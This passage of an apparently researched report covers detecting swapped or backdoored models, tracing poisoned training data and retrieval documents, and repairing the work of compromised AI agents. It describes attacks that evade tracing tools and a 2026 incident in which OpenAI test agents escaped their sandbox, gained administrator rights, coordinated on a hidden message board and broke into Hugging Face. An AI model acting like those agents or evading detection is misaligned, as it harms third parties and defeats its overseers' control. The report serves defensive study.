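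| The test of Gao and colleagues | 500 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The score is the chance that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour.

The probability method reliably detected changes as small as a single training step on one conversation or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. All three methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common way of training an adapter. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. An attacker who trains an adapter briefly may therefore escape notice. None of the 290 versions contained a deliberate backdoor, but ordinary training that adds one would probably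 shift the same probabilities.

The method works only on services that return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did. A vendor, or an intruder at the vendor, could recognise the one-letter request and answer it with the old model. To make this harder, the company could disguise its tests as ordinary requests, since prompts of up to about 33 tokens worked at least as well as the single letter.

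### How precisely repeated tests date a change

Suppose the company tests its rented model weekly, and the model passes on day 35 and fails on day 42. At best, this dates the change to within a week, during which the agent made 3,500 payments. An hourly test could narrow that period to one hour, or about 21 payments.

The model may also have changed before the last test it passed. If each test independently has a 77% chance of detecting the change, there is about a 23% chance that the change came before day 35 and a 5% chance that it came before day 28. But a change subtle enough to escape one test is more likely to escape the next, so the company may need to go back further.

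More frequent tests produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, weekly testing produces two or three a year and hourly testing more than 400. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 services hourly for over four months. They compared adjacent sets of 24 hourly replies and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

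The rule flagged 37 suspected changes. The date of each should be close to the point where the difference between the two sets peaks, but the researchers had no confirmed dates to check these estimates against. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined said it changed its systems regularly.

An investigator who finds such a change still has to identify its cause, because the method responds to new hardware and software as well as to new weights. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the service displayed tokens. The services averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, so a sixty-day suspect window has about a 13% chance of containing one by coincidence.

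A company that starts testing after the supplier complains has no earlier test answers to compare with, so it has to use the inputs and outputs it saved while the agent was running.

### Running saved inputs again

The company can give a trusted copy of the model the saved input that led to the day 52 payment. If the copy also diverts the money, the cause is probably in the input, such as a false note from memory. If it doesn't, the model that was running on day 52 may have been changed.

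One run isn't enough to decide. If a false note works 60% of the time, the lowest rate Pulipaka and colleagues found, there is only about a 1% chance of five clean runs in a row, so five clean runs would be good evidence against such a note. If the input causes a diversion in only one run in a hundred, the company needs about 300 runs to be likely to see one, by the same formula used for sampling payments.

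The company also can't expect the copy to reproduce the original text exactly, even with random sampling turned off. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a service processes each request in a batch with others, whose contents slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities fluctuated around their averages. A small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

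The test of Gao and colleagues needs several answers to each prompt, but an agent normally handles an invoice only once. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's outputs, describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the model being tested. A trusted copy of the model answers the same prompt about 100 times. The test scores every answer, including the original, by how highly the copy ranks its tokens, then finds the original's position among the copy's scores. If the same model produced all the answers, the originals' positions across many different prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

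Zhu and colleagues designed this test to check live services, but it seems well suited to saved records. The company could apply it to 50 payments from each day. If the positions are evenly spread until day 39 and bunch at one end from day 40, the model probably changed around day 40. The test needs the agent's full input, though, which many agents don't save. It also shows only that the answers changed as a group, so it can't identify which payments were bad.

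A model's published weights may be a poor choice of trusted copy, because a vendor's normal service may not match them. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than a different model's answers would have. If the company compares its saved answers with those from downloaded weights, it may mistake a vendor's long-standing compression for an attack. To avoid this, it can run the same comparison on answers from just after day 0, when it knows the agent was sound, and check whether later results differ from that baseline.

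A copy with the same backdoor as the original would be worse, because it would divert the payment too and investigators would wrongly blame the input. They can reduce this risk by also trying the input on an unrelated model.

### Tracing poisoned training data

If a backdoor was in the model from the start, comparing versions won't reveal it, but investigators may still be able to find the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for this. It needs the model, all its training data, and one input that the model got wrong because of the attack. It works as follows:

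1. For each training example, calculate how the model's weights would shift if the model forgot that example. Poisoned examples tend to shift them in similar ways.
2. Use these shifts to sort the examples into two groups.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one group. This means training it briefly to give every possible answer equal probability for the examples in that group, while still answering the rest correctly.
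4. Give this model the input from the attack. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent, and investigators set it aside. If its confidence falls, the group contains poison.
5. Sort the remaining examples into two new groups and repeat, until no further group proves innocent. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

The difference in step 4 can be large. In one attack on an image classifier, the model originally gave the wrong answer a probability of roughly 91%. Unlearning an innocent group raised this to about 98%, while unlearning a poisoned group lowered it to about 0.1%.

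The researchers tested the method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of attack. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (recall). The poisoned examples it missed had little effect. When the researchers removed only those examples from one attack and launched it again, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random.

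They also tried to evade the method. In one test, they added 10,000 harmless-looking examples to blur the boundary between the groups. This lowered the method's precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also lowered the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%. When they split the poison into two dissimilar groups, the attack stayed almost as effective, but the method's precision and recall were still around 97%.

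These results may not carry over to an agent's language model. The largest training set contained 2.6 million images, far less data than developers use to train a large language model, and each wrong answer was a single label. Usually only the developer has the training data, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do the tracing.

Later work covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to trace an attack to the participants responsible. In the 2024 version of the paper, the central server stores the shared model and each participant's changes at some rounds of training so that investigators can examine them later. That version also reports that Poison Forensics performs less well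 when the training data is unbalanced.

### Tracing poisoned documents

A document store is easier to investigate because the operator normally has all the documents and can remove one without retraining the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that somebody has reported. It retrieves the five documents that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the documents that are and retrieves again, until it has found five that aren't.

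In tests with three kinds of attack on three large collections of documents, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. When the researchers added either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the document would lead to the correct answer to the poisoned documents, the miss rate was at most 4.7%.

Other attacks defeated it. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, a paper partly by the same researchers, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The poisoned documents contained instructions that misled the language model doing the judging. The table shows the results for one collection, with a simpler attack in the first row for comparison.

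| Attack | Poisoned documents RAGForensics missed | Attack success after removing those it found |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box version) | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% |

The paper proposes a replacement, RAGOrigin, which relies less on a language model's judgment. It ranks the documents by how well they match the question and tests them five at a time to see which groups make the system repeat the wrong answer. It stops when at least half the groups tested have failed to produce that answer, which usually leaves a few dozen documents. It then scores each document on three measures: how closely it matches the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and how likely the wrong answer is given the document. It averages these scores, splits the documents into two groups, and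 treats the higher-scoring group as the suspected poison.

RAGOrigin found almost all the poisoned documents in all five attacks in the table, and removing the documents it found stopped the attacks from working. It wrongly flagged up to about 3% of sound documents. The researchers also designed three ways for an attacker to evade it, such as adding genuine text to the poisoned documents. On the same collection, it still found almost all the poisoned documents despite these evasions, and it wrongly flagged at most 4% of sound ones.

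RAGForensics had also withstood its own designers' attempts to evade it, so RAGOrigin needs testing by others. In the standard tests of both methods, the attacker planted five documents per question, as many as the system retrieved. The company, however, may be looking for a single false notice about a supplier's bank account among many genuine ones.

Both methods need a wrong answer to start from, which the company has if the supplier confirms that the payment on day 52 was misdirected. To check whether poisoning caused the wrong answer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the flagged documents and asking the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the cause is probably something else. Even if the answer changes, a flagged document may be an honest mistake, such as an outdated notice, because RAGForensics flags documents only by whether they lead to the wrong answer. It also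 can't trace attacks that cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

### Using the poisoned item to date the onset

Shan and colleagues point out that investigators can combine the poisoned examples with records of where the data came from to identify the supplier or the point where the poison entered. Investigators can also use these records to date the compromise. If the company finds a false bank notice in its document store, the ingestion record should show when the notice arrived, where it came from and which account added it. If it arrived on day 24 and the agent was already using the store, that is the earliest day the agent could have retrieved it. Once investigators have ruled out other causes, they can exclude the payments made before day 24, about 12,000 of the 30,000.

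The date in a document's record may not be the date the false text was added. Somebody may have added a genuine notice on day 5 and changed the account number on day 24, so investigators need the document's version history. Rebuilding the search index can also give every document the date of the rebuild. Investigators can check old backups, since copies made before the false text was added should not contain it. There may also be a delay between upload and indexing, during which the agent could not have found the document by searching.

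If there are several poisoned documents, the compromise began when the first one became available, and the tracing method may have missed that one. If the method misses 3% of poisoned documents regardless of their age, there is a 3% chance that it missed the earliest. The chance would be 79% when RAGForensics is used against the Phantom attack. After finding one poisoned document, investigators should therefore check everything else from the same source, especially earlier material.

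For poisoned training data, the ingestion date is usually earlier than the onset. If the vendor collected a poisoned example on day 10, trained a new model with it and put that model into service on day 30, the example could not have affected any payment before day 30. The vendor still needs the ingestion date because it must check every other model it has trained on that data since day 10.

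## Experiments on undoing what a compromised system did

After investigators find and date the cause of a compromise, the operator still has to repair its effects. Restoring a backup from before the compromise began would also discard sound work. If the paying agent stored a false record on day 31, the backup from day 30 would lack about 15,000 later payments, most of them probably correct.

Restoring a backup discards more sound work the longer a compromise goes unnoticed. Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001) made this point in *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, a report on databases that have accepted an attacker's changes as valid. They proposed undoing only the attacker's transactions and the transactions affected by them. (A transaction is a group of changes that a database accepts or rejects as a whole.) A transaction is affected if it read a value written by the attacker or by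 another affected transaction. Finding the affected transactions requires a record of reads, which the databases of the time did not keep.

Some affected transactions are still correct. If a clerk adds $100 to an account, the deposit is correct even if an attacker had already changed the balance. Jajodia and colleagues therefore also developed a method that reorders the history to put the unaffected transactions first, then looks for affected ones it can keep. It preserves more correct transactions than tracing dependencies alone.

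### Re-running only what changed

Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. It runs affected actions again with corrected data, so it can keep legitimate work that came into contact with the attack. The method is called selective re-execution:

1. During normal operation, the system records what each action read and wrote, and saves copies of the data at intervals. These records form a dependency graph, which links each action to the data it used and the data it changed.
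2. After an incident, an investigator marks the bad action. The system replaces it with an action that does nothing, and restores the data it changed from an earlier copy.
3. The system goes forward in time through the later actions that used this data. It repeats any legitimate changes to the data, because restoring the old copy removed them.
4. If a later action read the data, the system compares what the action would read now with what it read originally. If they match, the original result stands. If they differ, the system restores whatever the action changed and runs it again.
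5. A new result may change the inputs of other actions, so the system checks those too. It stops when no remaining action has different inputs.

Suppose the paying agent keeps a record for each supplier, with one account number for payments in dollars and another for euros. On day 31, an attacker's email leads the agent to change one supplier's dollar account number. The table shows everything that later used this record, directly or indirectly, and what happens when the company restores the old number.

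| Day | Action | What it read | Input after the correction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | The agent pays $8,000 | Dollar account | Different | Re-run |
| 44 | The agent pays €3,000 | Euro account | Same | Keep |
| 52 | The agent pays $5,000 | Dollar account | Different | Re-run |
| 55 | A report lists the sums paid to each account | The three payments | Different | Re-run |
| 56 | A cash forecast uses the report | Total in each currency | Same | Keep |

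Tracing dependencies would mark all five actions. Comparing their inputs clears the forecast and the euro payment, which the agent would have made anyway. If the log showed that the agent had opened the supplier's record but not which field it used, the company would also have to re-run the euro payment, and could stop there after getting the same result.

The re-run shows that the agent should have sent $13,000 to the supplier's old account, but it doesn't recover the money. To keep the re-run from sending more, the company would have to disconnect the payment tool and only record the payments the agent tries to make.

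### Tests of Retro and Warp

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. They recorded two on a decoy computer, designed two to be difficult, and took six from an earlier study. Retro repaired the damage in all ten cases without losing legitimate changes. Six repairs needed no human input, and two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker. In the other two, someone had to redo work by hand.

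Comparing inputs sometimes saved a lot of work. After an intruder changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired 7 processes, functions and files, compared with 724 when the researchers turned the comparison off. But when the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, Retro had to repair 880 items with or without the comparison, because every later login had gone through the malicious program. Retro also couldn't re-run the logins without the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to redo each session. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system, where the administrator might instead check the files those sessions had touched.

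Similarly, if a company's model has been swapped, every payment since the swap depends on the malicious model, so a dependency graph can't exclude any of them from review. The company would have to re-run all the payment decisions with a sound model, check them in some other way, or cancel the whole class of decisions, as courts have sometimes done.

Retro needs somebody to find the bad action first, but its successor, Warp, can start from a security fix (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*, 2011). When a developer fixes a flaw, Warp re-runs earlier requests that used the faulty code, this time with the fix in place. A request that now gives a different result may have been an attack, and Warp repairs whatever depended on it. The researchers tested Warp on wiki software with 100 users, who kept reading and editing pages after each attack.

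| Attack or mistake | Page visits re-run | Original running time | Repair time | Users asked to resolve a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script in a web request | 14 of 1,011 | 180 s | 18 s | 0 |
| Malicious script stored in a page | 14 of 1,007 | 179 s | 17 s | 0 |
| Malicious database command | 22 of 1,005 | 178 s | 30 s | 0 |
| Access granted by mistake | 13 of 1,000 | 177 s | 11 s | 1 |
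| Victims logged in under the attacker's account | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 s | 1,645 s | 0 |
| Victims tricked into clicking on an invisible page | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 s | 1,752 s | 3 |

In the first four cases, Warp re-ran only 1 to 2% of the page visits. With 5,000 users, it still re-ran only 14 of 50,011 visits to repair the first attack. In the last two cases, the fix affected every visit, and the repair took nine to ten times as long as the original activity. Chandra and colleagues blame much of this slowness on their unoptimised prototype.

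Warp prompts the user for help when a past action no longer makes sense. For example, one user had edited pages that she should never have been able to open. Warp removed her edits when it withdrew her access, and left her to decide what to do instead. A similar conflict would arise if a supplier had shipped goods because of a payment that the company now wants to reverse.

Both systems have to record everything in advance. Retro slowed a conference's paper-submission site by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. For the most demanding workloads, the slowdown was 89 to 127% and the logs reached 100 to 150 GB a day. Warp cut the number of pages the wiki could serve by 24 to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 GB a day. Neither can repair an intrusion once the logs from that time are deleted. Retro also depends on the intruder not having tampered with the logs or the core of the operating system.

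Recovery is also harder on busy websites, because many requests change files and the database at the same time. *Ancora* (2025) presents a system that isolates the operations triggered by a single malicious request, so that an operator can undo them without losing other users' data.

### Re-running a model that may change its answer

Retro and Warp both stop when a re-run gives the same result. Since a language model's wording varies from run to run, the company would have to compare only the account and the amount. Even then, some sound decisions will change by chance. If 1% of them do, re-running all 15,000 payments since day 31 would produce about 150 differences unrelated to the compromise.

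Ordinary programs also contain steps whose results vary between runs, such as reading the clock. Warp saves the original results of these steps and reuses them during the repair. An operator can do the same with an agent by keeping the model's saved answer wherever the input has not changed. The chance of getting a different result is another reason to re-run as little as possible.

The company has no saved answer for a corrected input, so it can run the day 52 invoice several times with the false record and several times with the true one, and compare how often the agent picks each account. If the results are mixed, the company still can't tell what the agent would have done. Similarly, when a program can give several valid results, Chandra and colleagues' system, Warp, guarantees a state free of the attack's effects, but not necessarily the one closest to the state before the repair.

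### What an agent's decision depended on

A program usually reads particular files, but a language model receives its whole context at once. *CausalFlow* (2026), which describes a method for repairing failed agent runs, treats each step as dependent on all earlier steps, so changing one step means re-running everything after it. This is safe but hardly selective. If the agent loads the same memory file for every payment, one false line in that file makes every later payment suspect.

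The alternative is to record which facts each decision used. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, tested this on 120 simulated workflows, including the choice of a supplier and the spending, approvals and reminders that followed from it. A model read records, made a plan and listed the facts each decision depended on. Retinraj then changed the facts four times, and each time the model revised either the whole plan or only the decisions that were affected according to its list.

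Revising the whole plan gave a fully correct result 100% of the time with gpt-6.1-sol and 99.4% of the time with gpt-6-luna. When the models used their own lists of dependencies, they revised fewer than 6 of about 15 decisions on average, but the share of correct plans fell to 73.3% and 87.6%, respectively. With a complete and correct list, the shares were 100% and 98.0%. The method therefore worked well when the list was complete, and most of the errors came from dependencies missing from the models' lists.

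One cause was that the models listed only what they had looked at. If supplier A was suitable, a model might never have read the records of B and C. When A later became unsuitable, the list didn't include the facts needed to choose between B and C. In a second set of workflows, telling gpt-6.1-sol which records existed made all its plans correct, but gpt-6-luna still got only 84.8% right.

Missing dependencies do far more harm than false ones. In a smaller test, Retinraj deleted about 30% of the listed dependencies, and neither model produced a fully correct plan. Adding false dependencies caused extra reviewing but didn't reduce accuracy. An investigator who isn't sure whether a payment used the false record should therefore include it in the review. Retinraj's workflows had explicit rules and one correct answer each, so real decisions may be harder to repair. For gpt-6.1-sol, the improved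 list also cut the total cost by only 4% compared with revising everything.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent of Retro for AI agents. The method starts from a memory that investigators already know to be false and uses the agent's records to find the claims, plans, tool calls and later memories that drew on it. It keeps those that an unaffected source also supports, disables the false memory and any unsupported memories that still carry its false facts, and re-runs only the steps needed to correct the last answer.

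In 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support, the repair method corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept all the valid memories and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

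The test for independent support is lenient. In Wang and colleagues' example, a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, and their method keeps the plan if one unaffected source supports the destination, even if nothing supports the budget. In the paying agent's case, a genuine invoice supports the amount of the day 52 payment, so the method might keep the payment even though the account number came from the false record. The company should therefore check each field separately. The method also leaves the final answers from earlier turns unchanged, but the company needs to correct every payment the record affected.

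### Effects outside the system

Retro can restore a file, but it can't undo what a user has already seen. If a repair changes text that was on the user's screen, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and corrected text. This is a compensating action, and the company needs several for the two diverted payments. It can pay the supplier, ask the bank to recall the $13,000, and send a corrected report to everyone who received the old one. It should add new entries to its books and leave the old ones in place, because the transfers to the thief did happen.

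Some developers of AI agents prepare compensating actions in advance. They borrow the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long task with an action that offsets it. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM writes these actions when it plans the task and carries them out in reverse sequence if the task fails. The sequence matters when one step relies on another. For example, if an agent raised a supplier's credit limit and then placed an order, it should cancel the order before lowering the limit.

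*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues against leaving recovery to the language model, because doing so is expensive and the model can make things up. Its software instead logs the agent's actions and reverses them, starting with the most recent. Systems like this are meant for tasks that fail partway through. Using one on thirty days of payments would reverse the sound payments too, so the company would first have to identify the bad ones.

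A compensating action may cost money, or there may not be one. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The agent can get a refund for a flight it has on hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. Atomix therefore separates running a tool from making its effects final, and checks whether to commit or abort before making them final. POLAR works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can review it before approving the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare how reversible each tool call is, and explicitly addresses the disclosure of information.

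Older systems can't undo disclosure either. Warp, for example, can't reverse the theft of private data, though it can help identify the people affected. If the paying agent emailed a supplier's contract to a stranger, the company can't make the contract secret again, but it can warn the supplier.

A compensating action may fail. For example, the bank may refuse the recall, or the thief may have already emptied the account. Before paying for an attempt, the company can apply the reversal threshold to the amount it could still recover.

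### Cleaning a poisoned memory

Deleting a false memory removes only one copy of it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the content can survive in summaries, search indexes and other copies, and reappear after an apparent clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a repair can cover only the copies investigators have found. In the example, the company should also search the agent's notes and summaries for the thief's account number.

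A repair can also remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested combinations of agents, models and memory systems. Where the poisoning had succeeded, 86.3% of repairs passed the test for removing the poison, but only 62.5% passed the one for preserving legitimate memories. If the paying agent lost a genuine note that another supplier had changed banks, the repair could cause a wrong payment.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 malicious memory entries and a score that rewards both removing malicious content and keeping useful memories. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Using the recorded source of each entry gave the best results, while a scanner for suspicious content scored only 0.036. No automatic method could safely repair an entry that mixed a malicious instruction with a genuine fact, since deleting the entry also deleted the fact. The paper's own tool sets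 such entries aside for a person to review.

If the operator has kept regular copies of the memory, it can restore the last clean one. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tested this in 10 trials after an injection attack. A language model identified the step where the malicious text had entered, and the system restored the copy from just before it. All 10 attempts succeeded, typically in under two seconds. The sessions had only five recorded steps each, so there was little sound work after the attack to lose. Going back thirty days would lose much more of the paying agent's work.

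### Restored agents that pay twice

Restoring an agent's memory without accounting for what it has already done can cause new harm. If the company restores its agent to day 30 and reconnects the payment tool, the agent may find no record of paying the invoices that arrived after that day, and pay them again.

*ACRFence* (2026) shows how this happens on a smaller scale. The researchers saved an agent's state just before an irreversible action, let the agent carry out the action, and then restored the saved state. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one. A bank might normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a restored agent can generate a new number, making the second payment look like a separate one. A dishonest supplier who controls one of the agent's tools could exploit this by making the agent crash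 after each payment.

Restoring an agent can likewise make a used authorisation usable again, because the agent may still hold it but have no memory of using it. An employee with access to the rewind function could then direct the agent to use the authorisation for something else.

*ACRFence* proposes keeping a separate log of irreversible actions that a restore does not erase. When the agent tries to repeat one, the software returns the original response instead of contacting the bank again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly advises asking the service what happened before retrying a payment request that received no clear answer. It also describes a service that checks an agent's authority at the moment of action and rejects out-of-date proposals.

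Repeated actions are a problem in more than one product. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found recurring failures, such as restored agents that relied on outdated information or had no record of their effects on the outside world. The researchers demonstrated attacks that caused a double payment, forwarded mail without authorisation and bypassed a malware check.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together so that they match, and lets the agent keep information from its earlier attempts. This works for files in a test environment, but restoring a payment system doesn't reverse payments the bank has already made. Before restarting its agent, the company should therefore mark the invoices paid since day 30 as paid and cancel any old approvals.

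Research on recovery is still thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll an agent back. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature on attacks against agents and classed only 2 of them as recovery measures.

### What an operator can correct in a physical plant

None of these experiments involved a physical plant, where an operator can correct only the present state. At the waterworks, staff can restore the controller's old settings in seconds, but the tanks still contain the water it treated. The old settings may also be wrong for today's water. It is safer to put the plant under manual control, measure the water with instruments that the controller can't influence, and choose new settings from those measurements. Staff can then dilute or drain the water still in the tanks, but these compensating actions don't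 work on water that has already reached customers.

The records are still useful for estimating the harm. Suppose the controller added 3 milligrams of a chemical per litre for six hours when the right dose was 1 milligram, and the plant treated 500 cubic metres of water an hour. The excess was 2 grams per cubic metre in 3,000 cubic metres of water, or 6 kilograms. With records of where the water went, the operator can work out which customers to warn and which pipes to flush.

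Re-running the controller is harder than re-running an invoice because, after the first wrong dose, the sensors measured water that the compromised controller had altered. If investigators feed those readings to a sound controller, they learn how it would have responded to the altered water, but not what would have happened without the compromise. To find that out, they need to simulate the plant and recalculate the sensor readings after each corrected dose.

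## What investigators found in real cases

Most of the cases that became public in 2026 involved agents that exceeded their instructions while their developers were training or testing them, not controllers seized by outsiders. These agents were not in charge of payments or benefit claims, but their actions affected real systems. Investigators had to work out when the behaviour began, which systems it had reached and what they could repair.

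### Two companies investigate the same intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the agents used.

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts had helped to reveal the break-in. Staff then used other language-model agents to read the intruder's action log of more than 17,000 events. The agents helped to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the log because it was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran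 it on its own machines. Operators that plan to use a model to read logs should check in advance that it will process such material.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The investigators recovered these actions from logs in a code sandbox the agents had used and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs.

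The compromise of Hugging Face began after the first recovered action. About 4,900 of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into the company's production systems, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's August technical report says the agents first obtained internal data from one of the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July.

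The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this at first. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role through its request to Hugging Face.

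Hugging Face had evidence of the damage but didn't know whose agents had caused it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know about the damage. The company in the running example would be in OpenAI's position until its supplier complained.

### How the start date moved back

The alert of 19 July led OpenAI to discover three months of earlier activity. Much of it involved an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The agents had also used this server to leave messages for one another. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's report.

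| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known unexpected file to the server | None reported |
| 12 May | Posted the first message to other agents | None reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet and wrote a file to an outside platform | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert the next day led staff to the test run, which they allowed to continue |
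| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | None reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems and copied data | None reported |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test runs |

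OpenAI's account begins 90 days before the alert that started its investigation. A company that kept its logs for the usual 90 days would have been about to lose the earliest record on the day it began investigating.

In June, responders came close to finding the problem when they followed the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

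The repair in July failed for a different reason. OpenAI repaired the server but then resumed its tests with agents that still behaved in the same way. Responders had rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws they knew about. The new server went online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI reports that some of the agents in the July tests came from a model it had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

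The server being newly built is not enough to establish 6 July as the last known good point, because a clean server doesn't show that the agents using it were clean too.

The onset date depends on which effects the investigator cares about. It is 11 July for Hugging Face's production systems, but May or earlier for outside organisations in general. An agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to search for a file on 13 May, and on 26 May other agents used such tokens to create a repository and deploy a small program on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were connected with the July intrusion. Hugging Face's reconstruction does not include them because it starts on 9 July. They would also have been hard for Hugging Face to spot, because the agents used real users' valid tokens.

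The agents' tendency to behave this way began in training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common over runs that contributed to the main model, and that in some cases training had rewarded the model for this behaviour. Because OpenAI describes a gradual rise, investigators have no single day to use as the onset. The earliest sign may also mean little, since an agent can write a stray file that leads to none of the later behaviour.

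OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let three outsiders work at its offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they saw and what they could not check.

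OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI told them it had chosen 26 June because agents first gained administrator rights that day. Their remit did not include testing this claim or examining the earlier incidents in training, the extent of the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it can't confirm when the behaviour began.

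The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised and expanded their report after each return visit.

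To check whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but recorded only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had short gaps. The paying company could test its agent's log in the same way, by drawing 100 transfers at random from the bank's list and looking for each one in the log.

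The investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. They tested their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had found exact times.

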